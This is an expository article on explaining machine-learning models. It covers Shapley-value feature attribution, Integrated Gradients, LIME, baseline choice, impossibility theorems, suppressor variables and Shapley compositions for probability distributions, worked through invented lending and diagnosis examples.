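# Explaining a model's single scores and explaining its behaviour

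## What an explanation of a model can be about

An explanation of a machine-learning model is an account of why the model produces its outputs. Explainable artificial intelligence, the field that develops such accounts, arose because the models that predict best are usually hard to interpret. A neural network or a large collection of decision trees passes its inputs through so many operations that nobody can tell from the parameters what any one input contributes. Such models still help decide who gets a loan, a university place or a job interview, and regulators have begun to ask for reasons. Chen, Covert and colleagues (2022), in *Algorithms to estimate Shapley value feature attributions*, give as examples the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation and the notices that American lenders send under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act.

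For the purpose of explanation, a model is a function f that takes an input x, a list of features such as a person's income, age and requested loan, and returns an output f(x). People who ask for an explanation want to understand some fact about this function, and they may have different facts in mind. That fact is the explanation target, which philosophers call the explanandum. *Unifying VXAI* (2025), a review of how researchers evaluate explanations, separates the target from the procedure that generates an explanation and from the product that a reader sees. For example, when a network labels a photograph, the label is the target, an algorithm that locates the influential regions is the procedure, and the resulting heat map is the product.

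An explanation of a model can have at least five different targets. Suppose a model takes a patient's symptoms and returns probabilities for flu, a cold and pneumonia. The narrowest target is one *score*, a single number for a single input, such as this patient's 0.7 for flu. The *output distribution* is the full set of probabilities over all three illnesses. A *decision* is the choice that a person or a rule makes from the output, such as ordering a chest X-ray, and it usually depends on a threshold that someone sets outside the model. A *sequence of actions* arises when a model acts repeatedly and each action changes its next input. Examples are a system that adjusts a drug dose every day and a language model, which writes its reply one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. The widest target is *behaviour across a distribution of inputs*, meaning what the model does over all the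 patients a hospital will see, including slight variants of this patient.

Researchers have found that confusing these targets leads to wrong explanations. In *Is Shapley Explanation for a model unique?*, Kumar and Chandran (2021) separately explained the same model's probability, its log-odds (the logarithm of the probability divided by one minus the probability) and its accept-or-reject decision. The explanations disagreed about which feature mattered most, and even about whether a given feature pushed the result up or down. *A Theoretical Framework for Explaining Reinforcement Learning with Shapley Values* (Beechey, Smith and Şimşek, 2025) covers reinforcement learning, in which a program learns to act by trial and reward. It separates the action a program takes from the reward that follows and from predictions of that reward. It found that earlier work often left unclear which of these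 it was explaining, and that none of it explained the reward. In a language model, each token is an output and then an input to the next step, so a request to explain "the output" is several requests, as Nguyen (2026) argues in *The Attribution Contract for Generative Language Models*.

### Local and global explanation

A second distinction is between local explanations, which hold for one input and perhaps its close neighbours, and global explanations, which hold over the whole region where people mean to use the model. *Explaining Neural Networks in Preference Learning* (2026) formally defines an explanation as a simple model that imitates the original with small error. The explanation is local if the error is small inside a ball of some radius r around the input, and global if it is small throughout the region relevant to the task.

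A linear model shows the difference clearly. If f(x) = β₀ + β₁x₁ + β₂x₂, β₁ describes how the score depends on the first feature for everyone, while β₁x₁ is what that feature adds to one person's score. In more complicated models, neither kind of description can replace the other. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, warn that a feature may matter a great deal across the population and hardly at all near one individual, or the reverse. *Learning Global Probabilistic Explanations* (2026) gives an example of this from lending. Income can suffice as a local explanation if nearly everyone with this applicant's income gets the same decision whatever their age. The global question is how consistently the model decides within every income group. The global question is not always harder to compute. The same paper describes a setting where a simple greedy search comes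 within a constant factor of the best global explanation, and no comparable guarantee exists for local ones.

### Feature attribution and the Shapley value

Most explanations that people meet in practice are local and concern a score. They take the form of a feature attribution, a list of numbers giving each feature's contribution to that score. The best-known way to compute the list comes from game theory, where Lloyd Shapley proposed it in 1953 to divide a joint payoff among the players who earned it.

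Chen and colleagues introduce the Shapley value with a company whose daily profit depends on which employees turn up. To find one employee's fair share, they imagine the staff arriving one at a time and record how much the profit rises when that employee walks in. The rise depends on who is already there, so they average it over every possible order of arrival. This average is the employee's Shapley value. In a parliament, a party's Shapley value can differ sharply from its share of the seats. Beechey and colleagues give an example with 100 seats, in which two parties hold 49 each and a third holds two. Any two parties together make a majority and no party has one alone, so each has a third of the power by Shapley value.

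In symbols, let N be the set of players and v(S) the payoff that a group S earns by itself. Player i then receives

$$\phi_i=\sum_{S\subseteq N\setminus\{i\}}\frac{|S|!\,(|N|-|S|-1)!}{|N|!}\,\bigl[v(S\cup\{i\})-v(S)\bigr].$$

The term in brackets is what i adds when it joins the group S. The fraction in front is the probability that exactly the members of S come before i in a random order of arrival.

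A machine-learning model becomes a game of this sort once the features are the players and v(S) is the score when only the features in S are "present". Take an invented lending model that estimates the risk that an applicant will default, and that looks at two warning signs, a low income and a large loan. It gives these scores:

| | Small loan | Large loan |
|---|---|---|
| Adequate income | 0.10 | 0.20 |
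| Low income | 0.30 | 0.60 |

An applicant with both warning signs scores 0.60. The comparison case is an applicant with neither, who scores 0.10, so a feature is "absent" when it takes the harmless value. If income comes first, it raises the score from 0.10 to 0.30, and the loan then raises it to 0.60. If the loan comes first, it adds 0.10 and income adds 0.40. Income's average contribution is (0.20 + 0.40) / 2 = 0.30, and the loan's is (0.30 + 0.10) / 2 = 0.20. These add up to 0.50, the difference between the two applicants' scores.

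The match follows from the sum property, the first of the four axioms from which Shapley derived the value. It requires the shares to add up to the full payoff minus the payoff of the empty group. Papers also call it completeness, efficiency or local accuracy. Under the symmetry axiom, two players who add the same amount to every group get equal shares. Under the null-player axiom, a player who never adds anything gets nothing. Linearity requires that if one game is a weighted sum of two others, its shares are the same weighted sum of theirs.

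No other rule satisfies all four, as the lending model illustrates. Its other three scores equal the score of 0.10 plus 0.20 if income is low, 0.10 if the loan is large, and a further 0.20 if both hold. By the null-player axiom, the first piece goes entirely to income and the second entirely to the loan. The two features are interchangeable in the third piece, so symmetry and the sum property give each of them 0.10. By linearity, the pieces can be added, which again gives 0.30 for income and 0.20 for the loan. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026) sketches the general proof, which breaks any game into pieces of this kind and handles them in the same way.

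Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, popularized this result in machine learning under the name SHAP. They restated the axioms for models but wrongly argued that symmetry followed from the others. Sundararajan and Najmi (2019), in *The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation*, pointed out that one can fix a single order of arrival and credit each feature with what it adds in that order. In the lending model, always putting income first would give 0.20 to income and 0.30 to the loan. The total is still 0.50 and the remaining conditions still hold, but these are not the Shapley values. *Mathematically rigorous proofs for Shapley explanations* (2025) repairs the theorem by listing a form of symmetry as a separate condition. The error doesn't affect the method, but it does show that the equal split of the joint 0.20 comes from an assumption about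 fairness and not from anything in the model.

### Integrated Gradients and LIME

Integrated Gradients, which Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017) introduced in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, suits neural networks, where features vary continuously. It moves in a straight line from a comparison input x′ to the actual input x, measures at each point how steeply the score responds to each feature, and accumulates the result:

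$$\mathrm{IG}_i=(x_i-x'_i)\int_0^1\frac{\partial f\bigl(x'+\alpha(x-x')\bigr)}{\partial x_i}\,d\alpha.$$

Integrated Gradients has the sum property and takes between 20 and 300 calls to the network. It often agrees with the Shapley value. The two agree on the lending model if intermediate cases are filled in smoothly with the formula 0.10 + 0.20a + 0.10b + 0.20ab, where a and b run from 0 to 1 and stand for income and loan. They disagree on a function that returns the smaller of two numbers. With inputs 1 and 3 and zeros for comparison, Integrated Gradients gives the first input all the credit, while the Shapley value splits it evenly. The inventors of Integrated Gradients call a preference between the two "somewhat subjective". They also offered a proof that their method was unique, but others found counterexamples. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn (2023) have since given sounder proofs in *Four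 Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method*.

LIME, the method of Ribeiro and colleagues, switches off random parts of the input, for example by deleting words from a text or greying out patches of an image, and records the model's score for each altered copy. It then fits a simple linear formula to these scores, giving more weight to copies that resemble the original. The formula's coefficients are the attribution, and they need not obey the sum property. If LIME gave equal weight to all four lending cases, the best-fitting formula would be 0.05 plus 0.30 for low income plus 0.20 for a large loan. The two coefficients happen to equal the Shapley values, but the formula gives the applicant a score of 0.55, while the model gives 0.60.

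### Why these methods need one number and something to compare it with

Subtraction, differentiation and line-fitting operate on numbers, so each of these methods must start from a single number (a scalar). A model with two classes provides one, because the second probability is one minus the first. With more classes, researchers usually attribute each class's probability separately. Noé, Perelló-Nieto and colleagues (2024) object in *Explaining a probabilistic prediction on the simplex with Shapley compositions* that this ignores the probabilities' relative sizes. To divide up a whole distribution, they had to replace ordinary addition with a different kind. Generated text is harder still, because someone must first choose a number to represent it.

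To credit a feature with a contribution is to compare what happened with what would have happened without it. But a model that uses income as an input can't run without an income figure, so somebody must choose what to put there. The resulting comparison case is called the baseline. A few methods don't need one. The plain gradient, for example, is the slope of the score at the input itself, but it can miss a feature that clearly matters. Sundararajan and colleagues give the example of a function that climbs from 0 to 1 as its input goes from 0 to 1 and stays flat after that. At an input of 2 the slope is zero, so the gradient assigns no credit to the function's only feature.

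Baselines matter because the attribution changes with them even when the model and the applicant stay the same. The lending model gives these Shapley values for the applicant with both warning signs:

| Baseline | Score at baseline | Income | Loan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither warning sign | 0.10 | 0.30 | 0.20 |
| Low income only | 0.30 | 0 | 0.30 |
| Large loan only | 0.20 | 0.40 | 0 |
| Average over all four cases | 0.30 | 0.175 | 0.125 |

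Every row is correct. The second row, for instance, compares the applicant with another low earner who wanted a smaller loan, so income makes no difference between them. Sundararajan and Najmi consider it useful to be able to choose the baseline. A lender explaining a refusal could choose one that shares the applicant's age and other fixed traits, so that only things the applicant can change receive credit.

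The freedom also leads to accidental choices of baseline, because many programs default to zero, which may mean nothing in particular. Chen and colleagues compare two versions of a linear model that make identical predictions for everyone and differ only in how they code gender. For the same man, gender gets an attribution of zero in the version that codes men as 0 and −10 in the version that codes men as 1.

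Averaging over many baselines drawn from real data, as in the last row of the table, reduces the problem but requires a choice. The missing values can come from the whole population, or only from people who resemble the applicant in the features already present. Lundberg and Lee defined SHAP in the second way. When Sundararajan and Najmi tried that version on a model that predicts the progress of diabetes from ten measurements, it gave credit to seven measurements that the model does not use, because those seven are correlated with ones it does use. Whether this is a fault depends on whether the reader wants to know how the model calculates its prediction or what can be learned from the measurements.

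### The case for attributing a single score

Because of these dependencies, results need careful reporting, and Sarpong and Commey propose a ten-item checklist for it. The dependencies are no reason to dismiss the method, though. One advantage is that its explanations are short. The lending applicant gets two numbers, each with a sign and a size that anyone can read, and Subhash, Chen and colleagues (2022) note in *What Makes a Good Explanation?* that someone deciding what to do about a loan may have little time or patience for more. The sum property also helps, because the two numbers add up to the whole gap between this applicant's score and the baseline's. Sundararajan and colleagues think this property is most valuable where the score itself has consequences, as when a model sets an insurance premium.

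Attributions can also be compared across models. If two lenders use different models with the same two features, baseline and scale, the attributions show in which model a large loan counts more heavily against this applicant. The models can be of different kinds, because the Shapley value depends only on their scores. An outside auditor who can submit inputs and read scores can therefore estimate Shapley values without access to a model's internals. LIME doesn't need that access either, but Integrated Gradients needs the model's gradients. Exact Shapley values require a score for every subset of features, which becomes impractical beyond about twenty features. Sampling random orders in which to add the features gives an unbiased estimate, and there are fast exact algorithms for decision trees.

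Shapley attributions also rest on stated axioms and a chosen baseline, so someone who dislikes one can be asked which axiom they would give up or which baseline they would prefer. Few other kinds of explanation allow such specific criticism. The axioms do guarantee a unique value, but only after someone has fixed the score and the meaning of an absent feature, which is why Sundararajan and Najmi speak of many Shapley values.

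Attribution has also been useful in practice. Ribeiro and colleagues trained a classifier to tell newsgroup messages about Christianity from messages about atheism, and it classified 94% of the held-out test messages correctly. LIME showed that its predictions relied on words such as "Posting" and "Host", which come from the message headers. "Posting" occurred in 22% of the training examples, and 99% of those were in the atheism class. The 94% accuracy did not reveal this. In their experiments, non-experts used such explanations to pick the classifier that would do better in the real world, and to improve a bad one.

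An attribution's usefulness therefore depends on what its reader goes on to ask. Bordt, Raidl and von Luxburg (2024), in *Rethinking Explainable Machine Learning as Applied Statistics*, suggest treating it as a statistic that summarises a large function, much as a mean summarises a large data set. A mean answers only some questions about the data, and people go wrong when they forget which ones. Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2025), in *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?*, turn this idea into a test. They consider all the models that would have given this applicant the same score, keep those that would also have come with the same explanation, and check whether these are any more alike in how they treat other people. Attributions can fail this test. Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, prove that for rich enough models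 such attributions can do no better than guessing at what happens when a feature changes.

The applicant with the low income and the large loan has been given two numbers, 0.30 and 0.20. She may want to know whether she would have been accepted for a smaller loan, or whether her neighbour, who earns as little but wants to borrow less, will do any better. The bank's auditor may want to know how the model treats low earners in general and how it will treat new kinds of applicant. Which of these questions can't be answered from the two numbers?

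## What the attribution of one score leaves unknown

Someone who learns that a large loan contributed 0.20 to her risk score can't assume that a smaller loan would have lowered the score by about 0.20, though she probably will. A second invented lending model shows why.

| Applicant | First model | Second model |
|---|---|---|
| Neither warning sign | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| Low income only | 0.30 | 0.40 |
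| Large loan only | 0.20 | 0.30 |
| Both warning signs | 0.60 | 0.60 |

In the second model, low income adds 0.30 and a large loan adds 0.20, whichever is added first. Its Shapley values, relative to an applicant with neither warning sign, are therefore 0.30 and 0.20, the same as in the first model. But if the applicant with both signs asks for a smaller loan, her score falls to 0.30 in the first model and only to 0.40 in the second. A lender who accepts applicants who score below 0.35 would accept her under the first model and refuse her under the second. The two models would also lead to different decisions for a neighbour with the same low income who asks for the smaller loan.

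The two attributions must add up to 0.50, and their difference always equals the score for low income alone minus the score for a large loan alone. That difference is 0.10 here, but the attributions don't determine the two scores themselves. For example, the score could be 0.70 for low income alone and 0.60 for a large loan alone. The loan's attribution would still be 0.20, yet a smaller loan would *raise* the applicant's score from 0.60 to 0.70. Anyone who read the attribution as the effect of changing the loan would then get even the direction wrong.

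One reply is that attribution has a different purpose, which *Feature Attribution in Directed Acyclic Graphs Using Edge Intervention* (2026) describes as dividing one prediction's departure from the baseline among the features. An estimate of each feature's average effect can't do this, because it doesn't determine how much of a joint effect belongs to each feature. This is a fair point, and both lending attributions are correct as divisions of 0.50. But people also use attributions to predict the effects of changes. Bilodeau and colleagues cite a study of cancer trials which concluded that eligibility criteria with Shapley values near zero had no effect on the survival results. That is a conclusion about what would happen if a trial dropped those criteria.

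### The impossibility theorems

Bilodeau and colleagues asked how well such inferences can work in general. They consider a user who sees the attributions for one input and wants to know how the score would behave if one feature moved up or down by at most δ while the others stayed fixed. They call this counterfactual model behaviour and frame the question as a hypothesis test between two candidate behaviours. For example, the null hypothesis might be that the score rises with the feature, and the alternative that it falls. The user may apply any rule to the attributions, including a randomised one, to decide whether to reject the null hypothesis.

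Two numbers measure how good a rule is. Its specificity is the probability that it keeps the null hypothesis when the null hypothesis is true. Its sensitivity is the probability that it rejects the null hypothesis when the alternative is true. Both are worst-case figures, taken over all the models that fit the hypothesis. A perfect rule has a value of 1 for each. A user who ignores the attributions and rejects with probability τ has a sensitivity of τ and a specificity of 1 − τ, which add up to 1. This is what random guessing means here, and the main theorem is that no rule based on the attributions can beat it:

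$$\text{specificity}+\text{sensitivity}\le 1.$$

The theorem covers every attribution method that has the sum property and a form of linearity. This form of linearity means that if a model is a sum of functions, each of a single feature, then a feature's attribution depends only on that feature's function. Shapley values and Integrated Gradients have both properties.

The theorem also needs two assumptions. The first is that the feature has room to vary around its present value and that part of the baseline lies outside the neighbourhood the user is asking about. When the baseline is the training data, one training example at a suitable distance is enough. The second is that the model comes from a class flexible enough to contain functions that follow either candidate behaviour near the input and continue in linear pieces elsewhere. Neural networks of moderate size with ReLU activation meet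 this condition, since they compute functions made of linear pieces.

The proof works by altering the model far from the input. With a single feature, the sum property requires the attribution to equal the score at the input minus the average score over the baseline. Suppose an applicant scores 0.60 and half of the baseline population has feature values close to hers. In one model the score rises through 0.60 as the feature increases, and in another it falls through 0.60. Both models average 0.60 over that half of the population. If the other half averages 0.20 in both models, the overall average is 0.40 and the feature's attribution is 0.20 in both. If the other half averages 0.60 instead, both attributions drop to zero, although neither model has changed near the applicant.

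Bilodeau and colleagues can combine any local behaviour with any attribution by tilting the distant part of the function. For several features, they add up one-feature functions of this kind, and linearity lets them adjust each one separately. A rule that uses only the attributions cannot distinguish the rising model from the falling model, so any gain in its specificity brings an equal loss in sensitivity.

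The theorem applies to two common uses of attributions. One is recourse, where an applicant wants to know whether to raise or lower a feature. The other is finding spurious features, such as checking whether a diagnosis depends on a watermark in an X-ray. For small enough changes, the plain gradient is a perfect test of whether the score responds to a feature, while SHAP and Integrated Gradients are still no better than guessing. The gradient does not have the sum property, whereas attributions that must add up to the gap from the baseline have to reflect what the model does at the baseline, however far away that is.

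### Average cases and trained models

A worst-case theorem shows that no rule works for every model in a rich class, but it may have little bearing on ordinary cases. Nobody designs a lending model to mislead the people interpreting it. Training favours some functions over others, and attributions might work well on those.

Bilodeau and colleagues answer this partly with a calculation about very simple models, f(x) = axⁿ − x, where a varies across models with a standard normal distribution. Take n = 2, an input of 1, and a baseline population whose values average 0 and whose squares average 0.75. The attribution is then 0.25a − 1, which is positive only if a is above 4. The slope at the input is 2a − 1, which is positive once a is above 0.5. About 31% of the models have an a between these two values, so their attribution is negative even though raising the feature slightly would raise the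 score. Across all the cases they consider, the attribution and the slope have opposite signs for between a quarter and a half of the models.

An error rate of 31% is better than a coin toss, but a user who always answered "the score falls" would do just as well, because the attribution is almost never positive. A user who knew the formula, however, could work out the value of *a* from the size of the attribution, and then the exact slope. So the attribution is enough to answer the question here, but only for someone who already knows a great deal about the model.

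The rest of the answer comes from experiments on eight standard datasets. Five are tables of data on wine origins, credit approval, chess outcomes, bacterial proteins and abalone age. The other three contain small images of digits, clothes and everyday objects. The researchers trained ten neural networks on each dataset and computed attributions for 20 test examples. To find the true answers, they varied one feature at a time by up to a tenth of its range in either direction and recorded the score at 20 evenly spaced points. For recourse, they checked whether the score was higher on average above the feature's present value or below it. For spurious features, they checked whether the score varied more than it did in 80% of comparable cases. They then tried to predict these answers from the attributions, using 40 different thresholds.

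SHAP and Integrated Gradients stayed close to random guessing in almost all experiments. The gradient, a smoothed gradient and LIME did much better on some tabular datasets, perhaps because the networks had learned fairly simple functions there. These three methods failed on other tasks, and on images every method was about as good as guessing. The results were similar when features moved by 1% to 50% of their range.

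The image results are less worrying, since each pixel counted as a feature and few people want to know what happens when one pixel gets brighter. The tables are a fairer test. The networks there were small and mostly accurate (99% on chess and 100% on wine), and nobody had designed them to mislead. The experiments show that the failure occurs in practice, but five tables and one kind of model are too few to show how common it is.

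A more recent test had a similar result. *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method* (2026) applied SHAP to features that a sparse autoencoder had extracted from inside a trained network, and compared the attributions with the measured effects of editing those features. Most of the associations between the two disappeared after a correction for the number of comparisons. Attributions for single inputs still predicted the direction of an effect better than averaged ones did, but they were not better at identifying important features. The test covered only one model, one layer and one task.

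### What the reader has to know about the model

The theorems do not apply to some models. In a linear model, dividing a feature's attribution by the difference between the feature's value and its baseline average gives the slope, which can be used to calculate the effect of any change in that feature.

Additive models, which are sums of one-feature curves, only partly avoid this problem. *Explanation Design in Strategic Learning* (2025) considers the score x₁ − x₂² for a person whose x₂ is 4. The slope with respect to x₂ is −8 there, so raising x₂ lowers the score. If x₂ is spread evenly between 2 and 5 in the population, its Shapley value for this person is −3. If it is spread evenly between 2 and 8, the Shapley value is +12, even though the person, the model and the slope are the same.

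Comparing many attributions works better. In an additive model, each attribution equals the feature's own curve minus a constant, so a plot of attributions against the feature's value traces the curve. The difference between two people's attributions for a feature is how much the score would change if one of them took the other's value. The second lending model is additive and each of its features has only one other value, the baseline, which is why its attributions equal the effects of removing each warning sign.

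Most models are not additive, and the plot can then be badly misleading. *We Need Explanation Cards to Connect Explanation Algorithms to the Real World* (Günther, Szabados et al., 2026) describes an example in which a doctor uses a model to predict heart disease. The attributions for age rise with age among similar patients, so the doctor would expect the model to predict a higher risk for this patient if he were older. But raising his age while keeping everything else fixed lowers the predicted risk. The attributions of other features, such as chest pain during exercise, can also change with age, and a plot for age alone doesn't show those changes.

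They propose that the model's provider attach a check to the plot. The provider takes the 50 most similar patients, varies the age of each, and draws the largest and smallest changes in the prediction as a band around the plot. The doctor may read the plot as the effect of age only if the band is narrow, which means the model is close to additive in this region. They also prove a version of this for all features at once. If there are d features, and each attribution has a variance of at most ε once its own feature is known, then some additive model approximates the original in that region with a mean squared error of at most d²ε.

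Even if a model is known to be additive, its attributions for one person may not show how it treats others if its curves can be arbitrarily jagged. In *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?*, Günther and colleagues applied their test to decision trees, which sort inputs into boxes and give every input in a box the same score. If missing features are filled in from the whole population, an applicant's SHAP values depend only on the average score and on the scores of inputs that share at least one exact feature value with hers. A tree of unlimited depth can put any finite number of other people into boxes so small that they contain no such inputs. Those people could then receive any scores without changing her attributions. The same holds for additive models built from such trees, and for any finite number of attributions.

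The result changes if the reader knows that the tree has at most K levels. It then has at most 2ᴷ boxes, and a large enough group of people uses them all up, so an attribution does exclude some ways of treating them. Excluding some possibilities doesn't necessarily answer the reader's question, and Günther and colleagues call it necessary but far from sufficient. They don't conclude that uninformative explanations are useless. Someone debugging a model can use an attribution as a hint and check it, and a false lead does little harm. The problem arises in medicine or lending, where people rely on the conclusion without checking it.

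Bilodeau and colleagues recommend querying the model directly when the task is well defined, which may be simpler than starting with an attribution. The applicant's question about a smaller loan takes one query: the bank enters the smaller loan and sees whether the score is 0.30 or 0.40. Broader questions take more queries. Suppose a user wants to know whether a model responds to a watermark covering ten pixels, and the score can't change faster than the pixels do. Bilodeau and colleagues calculate that roughly 20,000 evaluations would detect, over 90% of the time and with no false alarms, a response of more than 1% to a 5% change in the pixels. The number of evaluations grows exponentially with the number of features that can change together. Direct queries also require access to the model, which the applicant usually lacks, and someone has to think of the question in advance.

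### Features unrelated to the target

A query shows how a score responds to an altered input. Neither a query nor an attribution shows whether the feature is related to what the model is meant to predict. Haufe, Wilming and colleagues (2026) demonstrate this with two tiny examples in *Explainable AI needs formalization*.

In the simpler example, a model has to recover a quantity Y from two features. X₂ is noise unrelated to Y, and X₁ = Y − X₂ is a copy of Y contaminated by that noise. The two features add up to exactly Y, so the best linear model is X₁ + X₂. Suppose Y is 1 and X₂ is 2, so X₁ is −1. Against a baseline of zeros, the attributions are −1 for X₁ and +2 for X₂. The feature that carries no information about Y by itself has the larger attribution, and the informative feature appears to count against the correct answer.

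Statisticians call a feature like X₂ a suppressor, because it improves predictions by removing noise from another feature. In the second example the noise in the two features is only partly correlated, so the model can't remove all of it. The best linear model still gives X₂ a nonzero weight, which depends on the correlation and the amounts of noise. If the noise variances are 0.8 and 0.5 and the correlation is 0.8, the weight on X₂ is slightly larger in magnitude than the weight on X₁. A medical example would be a disease related to blood pressure but not to age. Blood pressure normally rises with age, so a good model uses age to judge whether a reading is high for that patient. According to Haufe and colleagues, Shapley values, SHAP, LIME, Integrated Gradients and plain gradients all assign importance to suppressors.

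One objection is that an attribution of zero for X₂ would misdescribe the calculation, because the model's formula contains X₂ and its predictions get worse without it. Haufe and colleagues accept that the predictions get worse, but they object to what people then infer. A doctor who sees a large attribution for a feature she knows is unrelated to the disease may reject a good model. If a hiring model gives weight to an applicant's sex, it may be exploiting a difference between men and women or removing an irrelevant difference from some other measurement. The attribution doesn't distinguish between these cases, although a regulator would care a great deal which it is.

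The example also shows that "changing a feature" can mean two things. Editing X₂ in the model's input while leaving X₁ alone changes the output by the same amount. But when X₂ changes in the world, X₁ moves by the same amount in the opposite direction, so the output stays the same. Similarly, a patient's blood pressure tends to rise with age, and in a well-adjusted model the two changes cancel. Neither kind of change affects Y itself, just as treating a symptom may lower a predicted risk without curing the disease.

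Some methods avoid giving credit to suppressors. One family, which includes the Pattern method, measures how each feature by itself varies with the model's output, and gives X₂ zero in both examples. *cc-Shapley* (2026) argues that attribution needs knowledge of the causes behind the data, because a suppressor becomes informative only when one accounts for a feature that it and the target both influence. But a zero for X₂ would mislead an engineer who wants to know which inputs she can safely delete, since the model fails without it. *Scrutinizing XAI using linear ground-truth data with suppressor variables* (2021) concedes that the effect of suppressors in practice is hard to estimate and may differ considerably between fields.

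### Two correct attributions for one model

In all these examples, the method and the baseline determined one right list of numbers, and the difficulty was what to conclude from it. *The Struggles and Subjectivity of Feature-Based Explanations* (Camburu, Giunchiglia and colleagues, 2020) argues that even a trivial model can have two correct explanations that disagree about which features matter. Its example model rates film reviews by fixed rules. It returns 0.9 if the review contains "very good", otherwise 0.7 if it contains "nice", otherwise 0.6 if it contains "good", and otherwise 0.

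A review that calls a film nice and then very good gets 0.9. Its Shapley values, with deleted words as the baseline, are as follows:

| Word | Shapley value | Score after deleting only this word |
|---|---|---|
| good | 0.417 | 0.7 |
| nice | 0.367 | 0.9 |
| very | 0.116 | 0.7 |

The Shapley value of "nice" is about three times that of "very", yet deleting "nice" changes nothing, while deleting "very" lowers the score to 0.7. The other explanation is a minimal sufficient subset, a smallest set of words that produces the same score without the rest. Here it consists of "very" and "good". Both explanations are accurate. The model applied its rule for "very good" and did not use its rule for "nice", but it would have used that rule if "good" had been missing. The Shapley value takes that case into account because it averages over all the ways of leaving words out.

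Neither minimal sufficient subsets nor Shapley values are better for every purpose. Minimal sufficient subsets leave out redundant words, but they can't show words whose effects cancel. In another example, a model adds up a beer's ratings for appearance, smell and taste. A good smell and a bad taste offset each other exactly, so the smallest sufficient subset contains only the amazing appearance. The Shapley values include the smell and the taste, but don't show that the two cancel.

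Deleting words can also create effects that the original text doesn't have. A third model rates only the smell of a beer and matches each opinion to the nearest aspect. For a beer that tastes horrible and has a peculiar smell, the word "Tastes" has a Shapley value of 0.26, while "peculiar", which determines the rating, has −0.13. This happens because the model applies "horrible" to the smell once "Tastes" is deleted. Camburu and colleagues suggest giving readers both kinds of explanation. In the film example, this would show that "nice" is a fallback.

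Attributions can also differ because the models differ. When two features are strongly correlated, a training procedure can rely on either and predict about equally well, so which one it favours depends on chance. Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026) prove in *The Attribution Impossibility* that no ranking of such features can at once reflect the individual model, stay the same after retraining, and put every feature in order. Rankings were unstable in this way in 68% of the 77 public datasets they surveyed. They propose averaging the attributions of at least 25 retrained models and reporting ties where the order keeps changing. In lending, income and the debt-to-income ratio are often correlated enough to make rankings unstable, so a bank could retrain its model on the same data and have to give a refused applicant a different main reason.

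## Explaining a whole output distribution or a generated text

A diagnostic model that chooses between flu, a cold and pneumonia returns three probabilities, and a doctor may want to know how a symptom moved all of them. Suppose an invented model of this kind looks at two symptoms:

| Symptoms | Flu | Cold | Pneumonia |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0.333 | 0.333 | 0.333 |
| Fever only | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
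| Chest pain only | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.50 |
| Both | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.40 |

Fever doubles the probability of flu relative to each of the other illnesses, so it contributes the ratio 2:1:1. Chest pain does the same for pneumonia, so it contributes 1:1:2. Multiplying the two ratios gives 2:1:2, which normalises to probabilities of 0.4, 0.2 and 0.4.

The usual way to explain the last row is to compute Shapley values for each illness separately. With a symptom-free patient as the baseline, they are:

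| | Flu | Cold | Pneumonia |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fever | +0.158 | −0.067 | −0.092 |
| Chest pain | −0.092 | −0.067 | +0.158 |

In a patient with fever, flu is twice as probable as a cold whether or not there is chest pain. Chest pain lowers both probabilities by a fifth, flu's from 0.50 to 0.40 and a cold's from 0.25 to 0.20. Flu's probability falls by more only because fever had already raised it. Chest pain therefore seems to count more against flu than against a cold, and a doctor might mistake this for a reason to favour a cold over flu.

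Log-odds don't help, because they show a similar false difference between flu (−0.41) and a cold (−0.35). Noé and colleagues also point out that, with log-odds, the intermediate steps from the baseline to the prediction may not be probability distributions. Here, adding fever's three contributions to the baseline gives 0.50, 0.26 and 0.25, which sum to 1.01.

### Shapley compositions

Noé and colleagues avoid both problems by treating the three probabilities as one object, a point on the simplex. The simplex is the set of all lists of D positive numbers that add up to one, and for three classes it is a triangle. Statisticians who study mixtures, such as the minerals in a rock, already have an arithmetic for such lists, named after John Aitchison, in which only the ratios between the parts matter. If C stands for dividing a list by its sum, the operations are

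$$x\oplus y=C(x_1y_1,\dots,x_Dy_D),\qquad \alpha\odot x=C(x_1^{\alpha},\dots,x_D^{\alpha}).$$

The operation ⊕ replaces addition, and ⊙ replaces multiplication by a number. Subtraction, written ⊖, divides probabilities instead of multiplying them, and the uniform distribution is the zero element. Bayes' rule is an example of this addition, since it multiplies prior probabilities by likelihoods and renormalises.

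A feature's Shapley composition is its average contribution over all orders of arrival, with these operations in place of the ordinary ones:

$$\phi_i=\frac{1}{d!}\odot\bigoplus_{\pi}\bigl[v(\pi^{<i}\cup\{i\})\ominus v(\pi^{<i})\bigr].$$

Here d is the number of features, π runs over the orders, and π^{<i} is the set of features that come before i. The average is a geometric mean. In the diagnostic model, chest pain contributes 1:1:2 whether it comes first or second, so its Shapley composition is (0.25, 0.25, 0.50). The first two entries are equal, so chest pain does not help separate flu from a cold.

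Noé and colleagues prove that Shapley compositions satisfy linearity, symmetry and the sum property in this arithmetic, and state that nothing else does. Uniqueness also requires the null-player axiom, because splitting the total change equally among all the features would satisfy the other three. With that axiom added, the ordinary uniqueness argument applies, because the logarithm of a ratio of two probabilities is a plain number and logarithms turn the multiplication into addition. Each log-ratio in a Shapley composition is therefore the ordinary Shapley value of that log-ratio. For chest pain, the Shapley value of log(flu/cold) is 0 and that of log(pneumonia/flu) is log 2.

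The arithmetic also comes with lengths and angles, from the inner product

$$\langle x,y\rangle=\frac{1}{2D}\sum_{i}\sum_{j}\log\frac{x_i}{x_j}\,\log\frac{y_i}{y_j}.$$

The length of a feature's contribution measures how strongly the feature moves the distribution, and its direction shows towards which classes. Noé and colleagues applied this to a classifier of iris flowers. For one flower of the species *versicolor*, petal width and petal length had by far the largest contributions, with lengths of 1.27 and 1.02. The contribution of petal length was almost at right angles to the direction of *virginica*, another species, so it moved the prediction a long way but barely changed the relative weight of *virginica*.

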